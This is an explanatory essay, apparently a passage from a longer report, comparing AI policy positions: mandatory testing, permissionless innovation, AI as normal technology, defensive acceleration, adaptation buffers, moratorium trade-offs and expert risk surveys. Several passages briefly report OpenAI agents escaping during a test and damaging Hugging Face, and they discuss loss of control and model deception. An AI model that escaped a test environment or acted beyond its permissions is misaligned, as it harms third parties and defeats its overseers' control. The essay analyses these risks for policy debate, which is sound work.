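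In his November essay, two months after signing the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for much more. He called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, and for risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company. KTVU reports that he still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. He has a commercial reason to say so, since Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same costs. His argument is still strong, because a signatory that abandoned the accord to catch up with a competitor would risk little more than its reputation.

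## What is the case for few advance rules and fast repair?

Many people disagree, for different reasons, with Amodei's view that the law should make developers test their models. Some think advance rules do more harm than they prevent. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. A third group wants to speed up protective technology so that dangerous models can do less damage. People often treat these arguments as one because they all count against licences and bans, but evidence against one may not weaken the others.

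### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer set out the first of these views in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He assumes that officials can't predict which experiments will succeed, and that existing laws, such as those on fraud, negligence and discrimination, can deal with most harm after it happens. In a 2026 article for the R Street Institute, he prefers "generally applicable regulations" to special state control of AI.

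Suppose a rule delays 1,000 products by a year, and each would have produced $10 million of benefits during that year. The delay costs $10 billion. If ten of the products would each have caused $200 million of damage, preventing all that damage would save only $2 billion. But if one of them would have caused $20 billion of damage, the rule is worth having. Thierer's case is therefore strong for ordinary software and much weaker where a few products could cause most of the harm.

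Some history supports him. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives examples. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress later passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

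Evidence that courts can't trace or compensate for harm from AI would seriously weaken Thierer's case. The gaps in liability law that the Hugging Face break-in exposed weaken it less, because legislators could fill them without giving up his general approach.

### AI as normal technology

Thierer recommends Kapoor and Narayanan's essay as a more sensible approach than state control, but their reasoning differs from his. Their main statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

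Supporters of this approach argue that AI will change work slowly, because researchers must invent a method, companies must build products with it, and people must then change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

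Narayanan and Kapoor also think control is feasible. Organisations usually give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so a machine that took its orders too literally would fail early. They regard deception by models as an engineering problem. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question.

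Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They start with the weakness of safeguards inside a model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. They contrast resilience with non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. They think non-proliferation will fail because the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread. If society relied on a few models, a single flaw could also expose everyone.

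Proponents of this approach still support some regulation. They favor incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency rules and more technical staff in government, all of which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. More cautiously, they support open models, competition and multiple regulators, while admitting that these would make a superintelligence harder to control. They mostly want rules on how AI is used, and would add new ones when new uses become dangerous, as regulators did for automated trading after the "Flash Crash" of 2010.

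Rapid adoption in high-stakes work without much testing would undermine their argument, as would a model that its developers couldn't bring back under control. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said he thinks the framework is right unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself.

### Their response to 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their May 2026 essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. They answered that their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They had never based it on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm.

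They did not expect an easy transition, and thought schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk from AI-assisted hacking. They called Project Glasswing an important but insufficient effort, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could secure their software. They were fairly relaxed about voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time. They worried more about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which they saw as an example of the government gaining control over what AI companies may offer.

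Their essay gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal process of government. By that test, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would show the first sign and often the second, but the third only weakly, since Congress would have created the power and courts could review its use.

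In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The list of their main essays in *At a glance*, which runs to that month, includes none devoted to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack fits poorly with their expectation that risk will come mainly from deployment, because the harm came from a test inside OpenAI. It also gives some support to their advice on resilience. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026).

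### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in 2023. He thinks that some technologies mainly help people protect themselves while others mainly help attackers, and that society can often tell them apart early enough to act. Markets also tend to underfund protection, because a company that stops an epidemic can't charge everyone it kept from falling ill. He therefore argues that governments, charities and investors should put much more money into protections such as vaccines, clean indoor air, early detection of disease and secure software.

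This argument doesn't depend on AI being normal or slow. Buterin takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, and in 2025 he suggested that governments build the means to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency. Thierer would be very unlikely to accept that. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, also supports the policy without relying on their premises. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal, and it concludes that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

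Buterin would be wrong if protective technologies generally helped attackers as much as defenders. Software that finds security flaws is a hard case because both can use it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites.

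### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that the best AI model keeps getting more expensive to train, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

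She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release, or testers can forecast a dangerous capability before it appears. If testers forecast it three months ahead and open models match it four months after it appears, defenders have seven months to prepare.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) gives the average lag since January on Epoch's general index. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but individual models vary. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier, although the margins of error overlap.

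Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are a little longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks and one from seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. The institute had previously measured a gap of six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on a separate index of hacking ability, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

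All these estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares private tests with public ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half, so a measured gap of four months could be nearly eight. But the buffer ends immediately if someone steals the weights, and criminals can sometimes get past the safeguards on closed models without waiting for an open one.

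### What defenders can do in that time

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the new closed model to search their own software for flaws before attackers get a similar model. Suppose software companies need two months to find and fix the flaws in a system used by hospitals, and that each month after that, a fifth of the hospitals still exposed install the fix.

| Time before an open model has the same ability | Hospitals still exposed when it arrives |
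|---|---|
| 4 months | 64% |
| 7 months | 33% |
| 10 months | 17% |

The installation rate is invented, but it shows why a few extra months are useful and why a good model alone isn't enough, since most of the delay occurs in the hospitals. Toner would use the extra months to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the latest models into common security products, and plan for recovery after a major attack. Rushed patches can also cause failures. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195* (2026), mentions systems that crashed in November because their operators had to patch them so quickly.

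Defenses against biological threats take longer to put in place. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, and governments can stockpile masks. These measures could take months. A universal flu vaccine or a drug that works against many viruses would probably take years, far longer than any current estimate of the buffer.

Toner thought the biological buffer had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported in early 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. President Biden's earlier executive order on AI had included rules on DNA screening. In late November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* mentioned a new national policy on such screening, so even this fairly cheap defence took the government much longer than four to seven months.

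### When attack is easier than defence

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, especially biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. They expect a Light-Touch world to include the open release of very capable models and rate its risks of misuse and loss of control as high. An attacker needs to succeed only once. If screening stops 95 percent of dangerous orders and 20 groups each make one attempt, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets through.

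Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack has many steps after planning. The attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text, and defenders can intervene at each step. Three independent barriers that each stopped 80 percent of attempts would let through only 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one of 20 groups succeeded would then be about 15 percent rather than 64 percent. That is still very high for an attack that could kill millions, and real barriers may fail together.

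Their other reply is that restriction doesn't work well either. If non-proliferation delays the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, governments will need the defences anyway. This argument is convincing against an American ban on open weights, since Chinese developers made the leading open models in these comparisons. It would be less convincing against an international agreement that covered China. It also doesn't show that the defences will be good enough.

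The two sides also disagree about how quickly defenders can move. In The Next Web's report, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

Toner accepts much of the objection. She doubts that adaptation would suffice if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to loss of control. She would also delay the spread of new capabilities for a limited time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on who can build or obtain AI. Combining adaptation with such controls is more persuasive than relying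 on defence alone, at least for biological weapons.

### How quickly people are adopting AI

Early evidence fits the slow-diffusion premise fairly well. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026) cites a large survey in which 80 percent of firms reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38 percent of employees told Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same share as in the previous quarter. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the pace "surprisingly slow".

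Anecdotal evidence from November 2026 is similar. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, as saying he still meets very large American companies that don't use coding agents at all. Another commentator quoted there puts adoption among the 500 largest at about half, with very low spending.

The evidence against the premise comes from the AI companies. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR study, commissioned by Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved in one year as much as they would previously have improved in two. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version of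 the study. Ball reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that sceptics also point to the company's rapidly growing spending on computing power, which could explain much of the gain.

A doubled rate of progress at one company is not yet the discontinuity that Narayanan described. He and Kapoor also argue that better methods would take a long time to change the economy, however fast researchers produced them. That may well be right about jobs and growth, but it is much less reassuring about misuse, because attackers can use a new model at once. If every developer sped up equally, open models would close a four-month gap in two months, but hospitals would not install their patches any faster.

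## Which beliefs about risk lead to which position?

Two people can read the same account of the Hugging Face attack and recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how hard alignment is, how soon much more capable AI will arrive, and how likely a catastrophe is.

### Alignment difficulty and time

The 2024 analysis that distinguished Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and a Global Moratorium also mapped which of the three is preferable, depending on beliefs about how hard alignment is and how long it will take to develop transformative AI. Transformative AI here means a system that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. If alignment is easy, present training methods are enough. If it is moderately hard, developers need experimental methods, such as tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. If it is very hard, either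 developers need fundamentally new ideas or no method will work. The table shows a simplified version of the result.

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if only two or three years remain | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with strict oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
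| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least up to about ten years | Cooperative Development |

Cooperative Development is best whenever there is plenty of time before transformative AI, because regulators can learn, defences can spread and researchers may find safer kinds of AI. Strategic Advantage is best when time is short and alignment is manageable. The main dangers are then misuse and hostile rivals, and a single project can keep its models secret and make decisions quickly. If time is short and alignment is very hard, a moratorium is best, since nobody could control the resulting AI, whoever built it first. A moratorium is also best when transformative AI is only two or three years away, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse or for conflict between states.

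The map assumes that its user starts out indifferent between the three strategies and that all three are feasible. It therefore shows which way a belief should push someone, but the push may be too weak to change that person's choice. Suppose a diplomat gives Strategic Advantage a score of −3 because she expects it to cause a war, and gives the other two strategies zero. If short timelines and easy alignment add two points, its score rises to −1 and she should still reject it. The strategies also differ a good deal in feasibility. The same analysis rates Cooperative Development the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest.

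### MIRI's ratings

Barnett and Scher rate their four scenarios on four harms. One is "bad lock-in," their term for harmful values or conditions that become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
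| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Both these ratings and the map are judgements, not measurements. They differ most clearly on a national race. The map supports one when alignment is easy and time is short, while Barnett and Scher reject it altogether, mainly because they assume alignment is hard. They conclude that an American victory would be about as bad as a Chinese one, because a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whoever built it.

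Dropping that premise would lower the project's rating for loss of control, but its ratings for war and lock-in could stay high because they depend on other premises, including that the United States might use AI to dominate other countries and that China might threaten war in response. Someone who thinks alignment is easy therefore needs another argument to support a race.

They also disagree about long-term private development. The map recommends Cooperative Development even when alignment is very hard, provided there are more than 20 years to work on it. Barnett and Scher expect AI to go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and they doubt that defences will keep up. The disagreement is partly about categories, since Cooperative Development can include strict licensing and Light-Touch can't.

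The Halt's low ratings on the four risks don't include the chance that it fails, though Barnett and Scher list its difficulty as a drawback. The 2024 analysis warns that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers more than others.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than c, where p is the chance of an irrecoverable loss, r is the share of that chance that the delay removes, L is the size of the loss, and c is the value lost by delaying. Suppose the irrecoverable loss would be everything at stake (L = 1), and a delay would remove 40 percent of the risk but lose 2 percent of what is at stake. The delay is then worthwhile if p is greater than 5 percent.

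Someone who puts p at 25 percent expects the delay to save 0.10, five times the 0.02 lost by delaying, while someone who puts p at 1 percent expects it to save 0.004, a fifth of that loss. They disagree about the delay even though they agree on how much it loses and what share of the risk it removes. The delay breaks even at a p of 5 percent. At 1 percent, no delay that loses 0.02 could be worthwhile, because removing the whole risk would save only 0.01.

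The formula omits risks that the delay creates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If a pause exempted national security, for example, work could move into military projects with less outside scrutiny. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that was needed. A pause would also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced. If such effects added 0.03 to the cost, the break-even point would rise from 5 to 12.5 percent.

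Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, argues that very high risks can be worth taking if only the interests of people now alive count. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone were below 97 percent, since even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

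He also considers how long to wait for safety research. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year. In a simplified version of his model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than this loss. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. If research halves it each year, the best wait is about four years, because the risk soon becomes small. If research cuts it by 1 percent a year, launching immediately is better than waiting.

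Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after a developer has a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. Barnett and Scher want to stop well before that point, partly because they doubt a developer could safely hold such a system while studying it. The escapes of 2026 support this doubt, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

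The 97 percent figure is the weakest part of Bostrom's case. It comes from an average in which very long lives in a few futures make up for everyone's death in the rest, and few people would accept that gamble for themselves. Bostrom partly corrects this in later models by giving extra years less value as lives get longer, and he says his results aren't policy recommendations. The mathematician Olle Häggström still finds the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*).

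According to one calculation that counts future generations, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. People who agree on the level of risk can therefore disagree about a halt because they disagree about whose lives count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. If so, better safety techniques might lead them to launch AGI sooner rather than more safely.

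### What experts believe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the group's latest results, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The table compares their answers with those from three other groups, whose questions were similar but not identical.

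| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers on AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | About 50% | 51% |

The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend. The 59 specialists are also unusual, since many entered the field because they were worried. They were asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

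The AI Impacts survey is broader, but only about 10 percent of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in an earlier round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the survey's questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction.

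*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of AI "doom" ranging from below 0.01 percent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people use the term differently. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

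With the costs used above and no risks from the delay itself, the 2023 median is at the break-even point and the 2024 median is above it. If the delay created enough risk to raise that point to 12.5 percent, the 2024 median would fall below it. The mean would still be above it, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more. Even someone who trusts the survey completely therefore can't tell from it whether a delay is worthwhile. The estimates are also for the total risk from AI, and a particular delay might affect only a small part of that.

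More than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That fits the higher estimates of risk, but the figure combines people who want to slow development with people who want to stop it.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed a great deal. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which they gave this an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasts have not moved in only one direction over the longer run. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an even chance by 2040–2050 from a survey carried out several years before AI Impacts' first, though it used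 a different definition and different respondents.

Wording matters even more than the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation would be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 answer for every task. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so at least one answer must be a poor guide. The 59 specialists gave AGI an even chance by 2033. On the map, 2033 and 2042 both fall in the middle column, while 2098 is far into the last column, where Cooperative Development always wins.

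None of these dates has passed, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. But they have shifted enough to give reason to distrust any plan that works only if AI arrives in a particular few years. Estimates of catastrophe are harder to check. A decade without one would surprise neither someone who had put the chance at 10 percent nor someone who had put it at 1 percent, so it would barely help show whose estimate was better. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, which relays an article from that news agency, describes a better approach by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. This can show who understands the pace of progress, but a good record on that is only weak evidence of good judgement about extinction.

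### Changing course later

When beliefs are this uncertain, a strategy that governments can change later has an advantage. According to the 2024 analysis, Cooperative Development is the most flexible of the three strategies, because regulators can tighten its rules in steps until they amount to a moratorium. Governments could also move from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, with some danger from progress that built up during the moratorium. A national race is hard to leave, because rivals join it and then have little reason to trust an offer to stop.

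The first part of this argument is correct about the law but optimistic about politics. A legislature can turn a reporting duty into a licence, and American air pollution standards did become stricter over several decades. But recent AI rules have often moved toward looser requirements. Colorado weakened its law, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. Stricter rules also can't recall model weights published while the rules were loose.

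The choice between moderate regulation and an immediate halt can depend on how likely legislators are to tighten the rules in time. Suppose moderate regulation leads to a loss of 1 if AI turns out to be manageable and 10 if it turns out to be dangerous, but tightening the rules in time reduces the 10 to 5. An immediate halt leads to a loss of 4 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, starting with regulation is better only if the chance of tightening in time is above 60 percent. If the chance of danger is only 20 percent, regulation is better even if legislators never tighten the rules.

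The second part of the argument has more support, though countries have reversed arms races before. Barnett and Scher mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the signatories destroyed warships. Those countries could count each other's ships, which is much easier than checking for hidden AI research. To move from a national AI project to a halt, a government would have to recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous, persuade its rivals to stop as well, and get the project's leaders to give up power. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after the surrender of Germany, the rival that had prompted it.

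Cooperative Development is therefore the better starting point for someone who is unsure and expects several years of warning. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks the next two or three years will be decisive, because American legislators would probably need most of that time to pass a first law.

### Measures that suit most beliefs

CSET recommends starting with what many proposals share, which first means skilled technical staff and workable procedures for managing risk. In their list of research questions, Barnett and Scher similarly think that emergency plans, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and data on the compute needed for frontier systems would help in most of their scenarios.

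A low-cost measure may still not be worthwhile to someone who thinks the risk is very small. Suppose a measure costs 0.0005 and removes a tenth of the risk. It passes the test for anyone who puts p above 0.5 percent, but at LeCun's figure it would save less than a fiftieth of its cost. To be worthwhile at that figure, it must also be useful when no catastrophe is coming. Incident reports meet this standard because they help companies prevent ordinary break-ins. So do technical staff, who help a government buy software sensibly, and shutdown drills, which limit the damage from a faulty product. People who oppose any special duties for AI companies might still object to making the reports or drills compulsory.

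Protecting model weights from theft would help a national project, a licensing system or a halt, but it can conflict with deterrence by sabotage. Barnett and Scher point out that such deterrence needs security strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments see and disrupt each other's work. A government that relied on it would therefore want less than the strongest protection.

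The Off Switch is harder to recommend to everyone, even though it might help against terrorism and proliferation. Someone whose greatest fear is a permanent dictatorship could reasonably reject it, because it would let governments monitor and shut down computing around the world. A domestic emergency plan for models on known servers would require far less government power, and governments could prepare one without first agreeing on p.
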